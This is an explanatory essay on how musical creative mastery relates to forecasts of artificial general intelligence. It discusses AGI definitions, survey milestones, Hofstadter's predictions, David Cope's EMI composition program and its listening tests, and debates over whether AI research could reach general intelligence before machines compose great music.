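# Creative Domains such as Music and Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence

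## What the question asks, and how definitions can decide it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ on whether it must manage every task or only most. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a similar level of ability, will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Survey researchers also ask respondents to estimate when AI will reach milestones, which are specific tasks such as composing a Top 40 song.

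Music and the other arts fit awkwardly into forecasts of AGI. A machine might prove theorems and run a company's accounts but write dull symphonies, and it is unclear whether it would count as AGI. Another might write superb symphonies and do nothing else. In *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music*, a researcher who works on open music models hopes that future general intelligence will come to understand and write music. This hope makes most sense if a machine could be general in other respects and still need to be taught music. Whether a machine's success or failure at music bears on AGI therefore depends largely on what the forecaster means by success and by AGI.

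### Three standards of creative mastery

Creative mastery means being as good at an art as its best human practitioners. People judge it by at least three standards, and a song can meet one and fail another.

Indistinguishability means that listeners or readers in a blind test cannot tell machine work from professional human work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, used a demanding version as a milestone. The machine must produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Only the sound matters, so a machine could meet this standard by adding one more competent song to a style that Swift had already worked out.

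Commercial success means that machine work wins a large paying or listening audience. On 13 November 2026 a rock ballad, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", reached No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, Korea's largest music streaming platform, and it was still there a week later, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026). The act behind it, MEOMURU, is a project of two experienced producers who wrote the words. The Korea Times credits Suno, a program that generates music, with the vocals, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* credits AI with the arrangement and melody too. The song is therefore the joint work of people and a machine, and outsiders cannot easily check how much each contributed.

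Originality means that experts value machine work as new and that other artists take it up. A piece published by the World Economic Forum (2016) illustrates this standard with a thought experiment. Its author expected a machine trained on Beethoven to produce passable imitations, but thought this beside the point. A harder test would be to train a machine on all Western music from before Beethoven's birth in 1770 and see whether it produced anything as radical as his music. Rohrmeier (2022), in *On Creativity, Music's AI Completeness, and Four Challenges for Artificial Musical Creativity*, explains the difference more exactly. A composer who finds a rare solution within the rules of counterpoint is creative inside a fixed space of possibilities. A composer who changes the rules alters that space, and nobody can check the result against the old rules. Experts, communities or markets have to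 judge it, and they need to know a good deal about the history of the art to do so.

A song can succeed commercially without being good or indistinguishable from human work. An executive of the company Treblo seems to have confirmed that "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, is the first AI-generated song to enter the Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) describes the song as "a genuinely terrible synthpop pastiche". It is not a clear case of indistinguishability either, because some listeners suspected from the advance snippets that it was AI-generated.

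### The possible orders

Two claims limit the order in which AGI and creative mastery can arrive.

1. Mastery requires general intelligence. No machine could compose as well as the best composers without also being able to do the rest of human intellectual work. If this is true, AGI comes no later than mastery, because the first machine to master music would already be an AGI.
2. General intelligence includes every skill. If this is true, mastery comes no later than AGI, because a machine that still composed worse than the best composers would not yet qualify.

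A forecaster who accepts both claims must expect AGI and mastery to arrive together. If the forecaster rejects both, logic alone doesn't determine which comes first, and the order is a question of fact.

| Mastery requires AGI? | AGI includes mastery? | Order | What logic lets a forecaster infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AGI first, or together | Mastery would prove that AGI exists; its absence would prove nothing |
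| No | Yes | Mastery first, or together | Inability at music would prove that AGI does not exist; mastery would prove nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Together | Either result would be decisive |
| No | No | Either could come first | Nothing for certain; each result is at most evidence |

The word "prove" is strict. A result that proves nothing can still shift a probability.

The two claims also need different kinds of support. Whether AGI includes musical mastery is largely a matter of wording, and one sentence in a survey can settle it. But whether mastery requires general intelligence depends on what composing takes, and people can be wrong about that. The answer may also change with the standard for mastery. Rohrmeier holds that musical creativity in general is "AI-complete", meaning that it requires something close to full human-level intelligence, but he exempts narrow tasks such as replicating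 one style. Someone who agrees with him could answer yes in the table's first column for originality, but no for a blind test in one fixed style. The statement "AI has mastered music" can therefore belong in two rows of the table until the speaker names a standard.

### What the definitions in use include

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Composing is a task, so on the natural reading HLMI cannot arrive before machines compose better than people do. The machines must also be unaided, so the Melon chart-topper, whose lyrics and production direction came from two people, would not count towards HLMI.

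The definition does not specify which human workers the machines must beat. A machine could outdo the typical working composer long before it matched the best, so if "human workers" means typical ones, HLMI could arrive before machines master creative work. The definition also says "machines" in the plural, so many specialised programs could satisfy it jointly. The music program among them would not have to be generally intelligent, and it could arrive decades before the last of the others.

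The same researchers asked a separate group of respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Composer is an occupation, so the same reasoning applies as for HLMI. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, 39 answers were in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, the fifth most common category, well behind computing and mathematics with 91. For respondents who named an artistic occupation, the date of FAOL could depend on when machines can do that work.

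The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more detailed definition, which the institute put to its panel of experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026. AGI there is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
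- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is less strict for composers than it looks. It has to cover music, because the first condition applies to every such occupation. But a tenth of professionals are above the 90th percentile, presumably including the best composers, and a system may also fail on a tenth of the tasks. Much of a working composer's week goes on arrangements, revisions and cues to a brief, and a system could excel at all of these without ever writing anything that another composer would want to learn from. AGI in this sense could therefore arrive before a system masters music by the standard of originality, though hardly before one can produce competent professional music. A footnote in the same post instead defines AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That raises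 the bar for each task but pools the tasks of all occupations, so music could be one of the exceptions.

Older and looser definitions make it even easier to leave music out. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) also used the label HLMI, but for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". A machine could meet that description with no musical ability. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant. Recent definitions still use the word. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change, uses a definition on which machines can automate "most purely cognitive labor", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines AGI mainly by the ability to do most economically valuable work. A forecaster who moves between these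 definitions and the HLMI of Grace and colleagues changes the answer in the table's second column, possibly without noticing.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience. He distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In training, the system receives examples of a task and feedback, and writes a program for the task. In evaluation, the program handles new cases with no further help from the system. A finished music generator resembles a skill program, so judging its songs measures skill. Measuring intelligence would require examining the process that produced the generator, including how much music it used. Chollet argues that developers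 can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and he concludes that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many skills.

That rules out the claim that mastery requires general intelligence, but it does not make AGI include mastery either. A system could learn as efficiently as a person and never have studied music, just as a clever adult may never have touched a piano. Chollet's definition therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, where either AGI or mastery could come first. Even if somebody taught such a system composition, it might not master it soon. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that the standard of comparison in Chollet's family is the ordinary person facing a new puzzle. Most people who study composition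 for years do not become great composers, and a machine that learned as well as they do might not either.

### Feasibility and adoption

A machine may be able to do a job long before anyone uses it for that job. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and for single tasks they counted something as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. If no machine has yet written a great symphony, that counts against HLMI only if machines are unable to write one. The reason may instead be that no well-funded laboratory has made a serious attempt.

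Confusion on this point may have distorted the surveys. The aggregate date for FAOL was about seventy years later than the one for HLMI, although the two are close to the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One explanation they suggest is that some respondents thought FAOL required machines to be in actual use, which the question does not require. Specialists can make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the wording on the survey's own page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is that machines "could be built" to do the work.

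Coleman (2026), in *John Coleman's Shortform*, claims that music has already passed the threshold of "digital AGI" with little disruption to the industry. He compares the roughly eight hours that the Chainsmokers took to make their hit "Roses" with under ten seconds for a generated song, a ratio of 2,880 to one, and argues that the scarce resource is attention rather than songs. He asserts that the generated songs are of expert quality but offers no listening test, and speed at one task is not evidence of general ability. His economic point survives both objections, because if listeners already have more good music than they can hear, even excellent machine music might change little. Legal rules can also hold back adoption. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that MEOMURU's producers have been unable to collect royalties because the Korean copyright association does not register AI-generated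 songs.

The three standards of mastery depend on adoption to different degrees. Researchers can test indistinguishability in an afternoon. Commercial success is a form of adoption, and it depends on marketing and luck as well as the song. Originality falls in between because other artists need time to take up a new work, so a machine might meet this standard years before anyone could confirm it.

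### The wish for a human artist

For both HLMI and FAOL, respondents were to ignore aspects of work in which being human is "intrinsically advantageous". The example in the question was being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but a defendant has a claim to be judged by other people. Without this exclusion, a few such roles could prevent HLMI from ever being reached, however capable machines became.

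Whether the exclusion covers an audience's wish for a human artist depends on what the audience objects to. If listeners in a blind test prefer the human recording, they judge the machine's music to be worse, and the exclusion does not apply. But if they like a song until they learn that a machine made it, they must be objecting to the maker rather than the sound, and the exclusion seems to apply. HLMI could then arrive while concert halls still hired only people and machine music fell short of commercial success.

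The Korean charts offer some informal evidence about which objection is more common. *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that many listeners learned only afterwards that the singer was a machine, and it quotes one online comment, "I dislike AI music, but I keep listening anyway". That looks like a weak objection to the maker. But these are scattered remarks from people who had already chosen the songs, so they are no evidence about those who switched off. The makers of such music behave as if listeners strongly want a person behind it. *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* (Richwine and Ross, 2026) reports that presenters and winners at the first AI Music Awards in the United States kept stressing the people behind the songs. The top prizes went to Xania Monet, an AI-generated avatar whose creator, Telisha Jones, said that she had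 written all the lyrics herself.

The meaning of some music depends on who made it. Rohrmeier mentions Jimi Hendrix's solo on the American national anthem at Woodstock in 1969, which imitated sirens and guns and which people took as a protest against war. A machine could reproduce every note, but it would be odd to call the result a protest. One forecaster might count the protest as part of the musical task, so that a machine without convictions fails at it. Another might count it as an advantage of being human and exclude it. The survey's wording does not settle which is right, and its only example of such an advantage, a seat on a jury, is very different from this case. Forecasters who read the exclusion broadly could leave out most of what people value in art, which would make HLMI easier to reach. Under a narrow reading, HLMI could require a machine that audiences accept as a witness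 to its own time.

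## The view that great music requires general intelligence

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program would have to live in the world before it could write great music. Near the end of the book he listed ten questions and speculations about AI, which Unearned Wisdom's *Gödel, Escher, Bach and A.I* reprints. One question was whether a program would ever write beautiful music, and he answered "Yes, but not soon".

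He called music a language of emotions and believed that no program could write anything beautiful until it had emotions as complex as ours. Before then, it could produce only "forgeries", or shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music. He had heard people suggest that a mass-produced, twenty-dollar "music box" might soon turn out pieces that Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer, and he called this "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He thought a program that composed as they did would have to go out into the world alone, "fighting its way through the maze of life", and feel all that happened to it. It would need to have known grief, resignation and hope, and to have a sense of humor.

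Hofstadter thought that machines could have such emotions. He regarded the brain as a very complex machine, and he expected programs to acquire feelings as people do, as by-products of the way the whole mind is organized, rather than through subroutines written for particular emotions such as love. His argument ties music to general intelligence because, if complex emotions come only with a complete mind, a program that had them would have the rest of the mind too.

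### The chess prediction

In the same list, Hofstadter doubted that a program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that strong would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person, and might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

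Hofstadter (2001), in the essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", conceded that this speculation had been very wrong. He traced the speculation to a 1977 article by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess master. Strong human players recognize at a glance what kind of position they face and what strategy it calls for, whereas the programs of the day searched through enormous numbers of possible moves. Hearst concluded that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to perceive patterns and grasp abstract concepts. Deep Blue still worked mainly by search, on much faster hardware.

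Hearst may have described human players correctly, but he was wrong to infer what chess requires from how people play it. Hofstadter makes a similar inference about music when he argues that a machine would need a life to draw on because people draw on their lives to write moving music. Deep Blue's victory shows that such an inference can fail, so anyone who applies it to music needs a further reason to trust it.

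Music may still be different from chess. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so a program can look ahead and compare outcomes. Composers may change the rules, and no comparable result shows whether a symphony is good. Hofstadter concluded that chess, like calculation before it, had turned out to be more mechanical than people had realized, and that human intelligence as a whole was as profound as ever. That is a reasonable reading of one defeat, but in 1979 he had judged that both chess and music required general intelligence, so the defeat does count against his judgement about which skills require it.

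### How EMI composed

The challenge to his prediction about music came from Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Cope told Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, that he started it in the early 1980s because he was blocked on an opera commission. He wanted a program that would compose in his style and prompt him to start composing again. He later gave it scores by Bach, Mozart, Chopin and others to find out what style was.

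The basic idea was two centuries old. In the musical dice games of the eighteenth century, a player threw dice to decide which ready-made bar came next. One game attributed to Mozart has sixteen bars, with eleven options for each, because two dice have eleven possible totals. Cope, in *Recombinant Music* (1991), gives the number of possible pieces as 45,949,729,863,572,161, which is 11 to the power of 16. The composers of these games wrote the bars to be interchangeable. Cope wanted to recombine music that nobody had designed for the purpose, and when he shuffled the beats of two Mozart sonata movements at random, the result was "musical gibberish". His program worked in a more orderly way:

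1. It looked for "signatures", short patterns that recur in several of a composer's works. It compared the distances between successive notes rather than the notes themselves. Two bars of one Mozart sonata share fewer than half their pitches, but in semitones their melodies move by 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 and by 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1. If the program allows each step to differ by one semitone, the two bars match. With too little tolerance it misses signatures, and with too much it accepts patterns that are typical of nobody.
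2. It cut the remaining music into fragments and labelled each by its harmonic function, such as "tonic" for the home chord or "dominant" for the chord that leads back to it. The labels could also record where in a phrase the fragment came from. Signatures usually fall near the ends of phrases, and the program kept them there.
3. It took the sequence of labels from one of the original works as a template, and filled each place with a fragment that carried the right label, from any of the works. Finally it shifted fragments up or down so that the melody moved by small steps, as Mozart's does.

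Much of the result therefore came from people. In Cope's published example of a new "Mozart" sonata movement, the fragments and the order of harmonies came from Mozart's own scores, and Cope decided where phrases should repeat or contrast.

In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter compares EMI's method to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece has to fit its neighbors and make sense in the picture. He admits that he would have paid little attention to EMI if he had only read about its design. But in 1995 he played one of its mazurkas in the style of Chopin, and it seemed to him to express something. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he adds that he might not have believed the piece was a lost Chopin mazurka, but would readily have believed that a music student who loved Chopin had written it.

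### What listeners could tell

In October 1997 Hofstadter presided over a contest at the University of Oregon. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI, and one by her husband, Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience decided that Larson's piece was the computer's and that EMI's was genuine Bach, which Larson found "very disconcerting". George Johnson reported the result for the New York Times in an article available online as *Silicon Bach* (1998).

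The result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Johnson does not report the size of the audience or the number of votes for each piece, so the majority could have been narrow. The audience was matching three pieces to three composers, so once it had taken Larson's piece for the computer's, it had to credit EMI's piece wrongly to either Bach or Larson. Random matching would have credited EMI's piece to Bach one time in three.

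Other informal tests gave mixed results. At one of Cope's talks, where the audience likewise had to pick the real Bach out of three pieces, ten people chose the Bach, ten chose the program's piece and seven chose a human imitation, which is about what guessing would produce. At Hofstadter's lectures, about two-thirds of the audience usually recognized the real Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. But at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the real Chopin for the computer's work. Cope eventually stopped giving audiences the test, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2016), nobody had carried out a formal study.

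These tests suggest that even experts sometimes could not tell EMI's short pieces from human compositions. EMI did less well over longer stretches. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach, but that after twenty or thirty seconds it made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. Linda Burman-Hall, who played the solo part in EMI's Mozart-style piano concerto, thought the program was best at imitating restrained, logical composers. It did worse with Beethoven and with Bach's son Carl Philipp Emanuel, in whose music she heard a man having second thoughts, wandering off and coming back with remorse. Cope conceded that EMI's music was beautiful but "maybe not profound".

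### Hofstadter's change of mind

Few people in Hofstadter's audiences seemed upset by EMI, but Hutson relates that a man at a musicology conference in Germany pushed Cope and told him that he had killed music. Hofstadter was shaken too. He writes in *Sounds Like Bach* that in his gloomier moods he saw three possible lessons: Chopin was shallower than he had thought, music was, or the human mind was.

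These three possibilities would affect Hofstadter's argument differently. If only Chopin is shallow, other great music may still need a mind behind it. If music in general is shallow, the argument fails, because a simple program could write masterpieces without understanding anything. If the mind is shallow, the argument can survive. Great music would still require a mind, but a mind would be much easier to build than Hofstadter had supposed.

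His later statements tend to support this last possibility. In May 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was "terrified", and explained afterwards that he feared AI would show the most valued human qualities to be disappointingly easy to mechanize. In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, he said large language models had made him feel that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He described his lifelong beliefs collapsing as computers achieved goals once thought distant, including chess, Go, translation and even writing poetry. He said the systems still made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people, but he thought that might change very soon. Part of him expected AI to eclipse people in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea.

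Someone could accept all of this and still hold that great music needs a mind. Hofstadter mostly revised his view of how hard a mind is to build, and he was even willing to say that something in the newest language models merited the word "I". Cope took nearly the opposite view. When Garcia asked him whether computers were creative, he said yes, and added that "creativity is simple; consciousness, intelligence, those are hard."

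### Does a composer need a life?

The appeal to experience has continued since EMI. Axios' *AI's creative block* (2025) applies it to language models, which have been trained on a great deal of text but have never felt sunlight, known a parent or faced death. The article also contrasts the prompts people give a model with those artists get from their own lives. It leaves open the possibility that a language model in a robot's body might one day make something people would recognize as art.

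The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a related argument, describing art as a long series of choices. Someone who types one line into a music generator makes very few of the choices in a song, and the program fills in the rest from patterns in earlier musicians' choices. This is a good reason to doubt that the person is a composer, but it does not show that the song must be bad or that a system would need to be intelligent in other fields to make the remaining choices.

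As an argument about AGI, the case from lived experience needs three premises:

1. Great music conveys what it is like to live, and this is a large part of its value.
2. Only something that has lived and felt can compose such music.
3. Anything with a life and feelings of that kind is generally intelligent.

Cope had reason to doubt that the value of music lies in what its composer felt. He liked to play EMI's pieces to people who did not know where they came from. He told Johnson that these people were obviously moved and speculated about what the composer was trying to say, but would not admit to having been moved once they learned that a machine had written the music. He concluded that listeners largely supply the meaning of music themselves. His listeners might have answered that they wanted contact with another person and had been tricked, much as a love letter loses its point if it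 turns out to be a prank. The pianist whose essay the World Economic Forum published feels this way about poetry, and doubts that he would care about Keats if a neural network had produced the same words. However, this argument does not link great music to AGI, because if listeners want a human composer, even the most intelligent machine would disappoint them as much as EMI did.

Great music may require life experience somewhere in its history, but not necessarily in the program that assembles it. EMI had no such experience, but it worked from the scores of Chopin, who had. A record player can reproduce a moving song without feeling anything. EMI did more than replay recordings, but the turns of phrase that moved people were ones that a person had written first. The same applies to current music generators, which learn from far more human music than EMI did. Hofstadter took some comfort in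 EMI's dependence on earlier composers for its styles. But he recognized that this was little comfort, since human composers borrow too, and he could not say how much of music was made of "riffs".

The borrowing argument works best for imitation. A program can inherit from past scores only the feelings that people have already put into them, while a composer's life may supply something new. Beethoven's Waldstein sonata may be an example. Its theme has twenty notes, and the opening chord comes sixteen times. The World Economic Forum essay raises the possibility that Beethoven pounded out the same chord partly because he was losing his hearing. If so, the idea came from his body as well as from the music he had studied.

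But we can know where an idea came from without knowing whether it could have come from somewhere else. We can describe the Waldstein theme without mentioning Beethoven's deafness, and a program could find it by trying departures from usual practice. da Silva (2003), in *David Cope and Experiments in Musical Intelligence*, argues that any musical style can be defined by constraints and that composing is an algorithmic process whoever does it. Even if he is right, a style's constraints are much easier to write down after somebody has invented the style. A program that invented styles would generate a vast number of bad ones, and it or someone else would have to recognize the few worth keeping. It is unclear whether recognizing them requires life experience, or only a good model of what listeners with that experience will come to value.

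The step from having lived a life to having general intelligence is the weakest in the argument. Small children feel joy and grief intensely but cannot do accounts, and a machine might acquire enough experience to compose well and still be useless at engineering or law. Hofstadter would reply that emotions as complex as an adult's come only with a complete mind, but that was a conjecture, as was the similar idea behind his imaginary chess player that preferred to talk about poetry. Knowledge might be a better link between great music and general intelligence. Rohrmeier observed that people need to know a good deal about the history of an art to judge a break with its rules, and a composer who hopes to persuade them probably needs to know it too. This would make a great composer broadly intelligent, though perhaps not intelligent enough to count as an AGI.

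### Moving the goalposts

Critics of Hofstadter's view can accuse its defenders of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. On this account, the defenders held that composing like Chopin required a soul, but once EMI could do it, they dismissed the results as pastiche and chose a different test.

The best reply is that imitation was never the standard for great music. The World Economic Forum essayist thought that imitation had "never been all that hard". Beethoven was great because he took the sonata apart. In the late sonata Opus 110, movements run into each other and a fugue interrupts a lament, so nobody can be sure how many movements there are. Others had drawn the same distinction before EMI existed. The Independent's article on the program quotes Igor Stravinsky as saying, some three decades earlier, that once a computer had quantified his musical characteristics he would "try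 to do something different". Hofstadter also wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that computers would find "no new kinds of beauty" for a long time, and he expected forgeries in the meantime.

EMI did not meet the standard for originality, which had been set before the program existed, because it needed someone else's style to start from. But in the same passage Hofstadter had also scoffed at the idea of a mass-produced, twenty-dollar music box that would produce new Bach and Chopin, which was a prediction about imitation. EMI was neither mass-produced nor that cheap, and it did not match those composers consistently, so it did not refute him outright. It came close enough that he reconsidered, and listening tests of current systems now bear on the same question. Plus Magazine's *The eternal golden braid* (2019) also gives weight to imitation. It describes a London stage show in which the mathematician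 Marcus du Sautoy asked an audience to tell a computer's music from Bach's, and it treats failure to tell them apart as grounds for calling the machine creative. Anyone who accepted that test in advance cannot reject it because a machine has done well on it.

Defenders of the originality standard can protect themselves from the charge by naming their test now. One candidate is the experiment of training a machine only on music from before 1770. The same essayist also suggests training one on all music up to 1960 to see whether it arrives at anything like Hendrix, the Beatles or Zappa. Experts would still have to decide what counted as equally radical, and they would do so knowing how music history had gone. Many of Beethoven's contemporaries, without that hindsight, heard his music as noise.

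## The view that general intelligence could arrive before creative mastery

Hofstadter's position allows AGI to come before great machine-composed music, since a machine with a complete mind might still need years to become a composer. Other people expect the same order for more practical reasons, without claiming anything about what music requires. They look at how developers train AI systems and where the money goes, and conclude that machines could take over most research, engineering and management while their novels and symphonies are still mediocre.

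Few people say outright that general intelligence could arrive before creative mastery, and those who come closest usually compare science with literature. In the interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (Patel, 2025), Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called a Nobel Prize "more likely than a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel" because scientific work has "more layers of verifiability". His colleague Felix Rieseberg expects AI to win many Nobel prizes before it wins a Pulitzer, according to the notes to Hoffman's podcast episode *Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg*.

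Neither prediction is quite about AGI. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of the people behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and is not generally intelligent. Douglas also had in mind AI that strongly assists the winners, a lower standard than winning alone.

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen came closer to claiming that general intelligence could arrive before creative mastery. He told Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that teams of two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies in about two and a half years. He also expected a model to match the median Pablo Neruda poem within a year. But on a scale where Neruda's best poems score 10, he thought AI would reach 8.8 within a few years and might never reach 10.

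Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in a written debate with Tsvi, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. The scenario *AI 2027* had persuaded him that language models could lead to superintelligence without improving steadily at everything, as long as they kept improving at the skills that speed up AI research. Other skills "can catch up later". None of the writers in this group makes the whole argument for music, but together they supply most of its premises.

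### Only people can judge music

Developers can train a model on the results of automatically checking proofs and testing code, but no program can check a symphony this way, because a symphony's value lies largely in how it affects people. *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music* reports that a model can get better at predicting its training data without making better music. Such a model may be "stable, clear, and obedient" and still produce lifeless music. The paper therefore treats human evaluation as unavoidable.

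Demski says the source of feedback limits what a model can learn. A model that only imitates human work can at best match what people produce in large amounts. If people choose between its outputs and developers train it on those choices, the limit rises to the best work that people can recognize. In practice the model falls short, because it learns the judges' preferences imperfectly and the judges often work in a hurry. Douglas adds that people are poor judges of answers and tend to prefer long ones. When a program can grade the answers, human judgement no longer sets the limit.

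For mathematics that last step matters a great deal, since a theorem can be true even if nobody can see why. Music may not need it. If great music is music that people can recognize as great, then a model trained on good human judgement could in principle reach the top. Altman made this point about poetry to Cowen, saying that even if nobody at OpenAI can write a 10, people may be able to decide when something is a 10, and "that might be all that we need".

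Cowen worried about who would decide which poems are great. Developers often grade writing with rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria. He suspected that no rubric captures the greatest poems, so training on rubrics might lead a model away from them. Hiring living poets as judges may not help if none of them writes poems that rate a 10 either. Perhaps, he said, humanity decides only collectively, through a process that is "a little mysterious and history-laden". Altman accepted that one generation may reject what the last admired, but he thought that even changing judgments could give an AI some signal.

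Their disagreement matters most for originality. Charts and listening tests show what people like now, which is enough to train a model to make music that sells or that listeners can't tell from human work. But they don't reliably predict which unusual new piece other composers will be imitating in thirty years.

The argument from feedback also has a problem as a forecast of AGI, because much ordinary professional work, like music and unlike mathematics or programming, lacks a clean test. No program can check whether a manager handled a quarrel well or a lawyer chose the right strategy, and Douglas himself cites writing a great essay as an example of work without a clean test. If machines learn these things slowly, AGI will also be late. The argument puts AGI first only if music is harder to judge than most other work of this kind. That is plausible for originality, but much less so for a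 competent pop song, which people can rate in three minutes.

### What the laboratories pay for

Music may also lag because the companies building general systems have little reason to work on it. Demski says that the leading laboratories concentrate on programming and on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, partly because these automate the work of AI researchers. Better songs do not help a laboratory build its next model. Even *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music* acknowledges that music "can look like a luxury problem" next to coding agents.

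The sums involved make this choice understandable. *Quality Threshold for AI Music Adoption*, by the market-research firm Sacra, estimates that the annual recurring revenue of Suno, the leading company specializing in AI-generated songs, rose from $45 million at the end of 2024 to about $147 million by September 2025. Patel described laboratories spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single base model, a general model that they then train further. On these figures, a year of Suno's revenue would not have paid for one base model.

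If the laboratories neglect music, their general models should trail specialist music generators. *By the end of 2025 will general AIs like GPT-4o make better music...?* (Harms, 2024) was a small prediction market on this question. For general models to qualify, their songs had to consistently make those that Suno, Udio and ElevenLabs were producing in 2024 seem inferior, without anyone picking out the best attempts, but they did not have to beat later specialists. A general model's own internal processing also had to take part in composing the song, so passing the request to a separate music generator did not count.

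Harms could imagine either result. General models might win "by virtue of scale", or no leading laboratory might think music worth the training, which would leave the specialists more than eighteen months ahead. Traders increasingly expected the second result, with the price of "yes" falling from 27% at one point to 11% later. These forecasts are thin evidence, because 39 people had traded with play money on a question that Harms would settle by his own opinion.

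One commenter there, who had built a web app that plays the sheet music language models write, reported that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had improved a lot in a year but were "nowhere close to last year's Suno/Udio". Those models date from 2025, so the gap may have changed. The comparison also favored Suno and Udio, specialized systems whose songs come with voices and studio production, while the general models wrote only notes for a program to play. The gap might have been smaller in a test of composition alone. Still, *Why I Want to Teach AGI Music* reports a similar weakness in the earlier GPT-4, which could write tunes in ABC notation, a way of spelling out melodies as text, but most were short and formulaic unless someone selected the best.

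If the traders were right, this would show that general laboratories neglect music, but not that AGI will come before musical mastery, because a specialist could master music first. Suno's estimated revenue more than tripled in nine months, so investors have a reason to keep funding the attempt. The newsletter Sound Machines (2026) reports that freely available music models are improving too, and calls ACE-Step v1.5 a significant advance, though it expects these models always to trail Suno. The specialists' lead is therefore better evidence that musical mastery will come before AGI, at least if mastery means making songs that sell or that pass a blind test.

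The investment argument works better for originality. Sacra's *AI Music Ownership Versus Licensing* describes Suno and Udio competing on song ownership and ease of editing as well as sound. Udio had been Suno's closest rival until it stopped letting users own their songs. Customers who want a backing track for a video have little use for music that changes the art, so the specialists may have no more reason than the laboratories to pursue it.

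### A route to AGI that avoids music

Demski's main argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better systems, which improve it further. No step in this process requires a machine to write a song. Laboratories would first automate programming and the running of experiments, which would give human researchers more time for ideas and bring new training methods faster. He cites two earlier examples of such methods: training on human preferences, which came with ChatGPT in 2022, and training on answers that a program can check, which came with the "reasoning models" of 2024. Eventually the systems would be good enough to take over the search for new methods, and could use it to fix whatever they still did badly.

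Tsvi doubted that the necessary new ideas would come. He defined creativity as forming a concept for oneself instead of copying it, as a small child does when working out what a chair is before learning the word. He saw very little of this in language models. He argued that models that stay uncreative "can't do much creative science", and that people cannot make up for this just by having more free time, because most researchers never have the ideas that matter and a genius has only a few in a lifetime. He thought it unlikely that automation would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. He gave the laboratories' current work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030, compared with the 60% he attributed to Demski.

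Demski replied that an intelligence explosion in the next five years "does not centrally require this type of creativity". He thought models already had a little of it, and that AI had so far advanced more through many modest improvements than rare insights. AI research is also forgiving, because researchers "can just try things and see if they work" and try again if they don't.

This last point is the best reason to think that AI research could advance without progress in music. Poor judgement would hold back music more than AI research. A system that is bad at predicting which experiments will work can run a thousand and keep the one that does, but if it writes a thousand melodies, people must listen to them before anyone knows which to keep.

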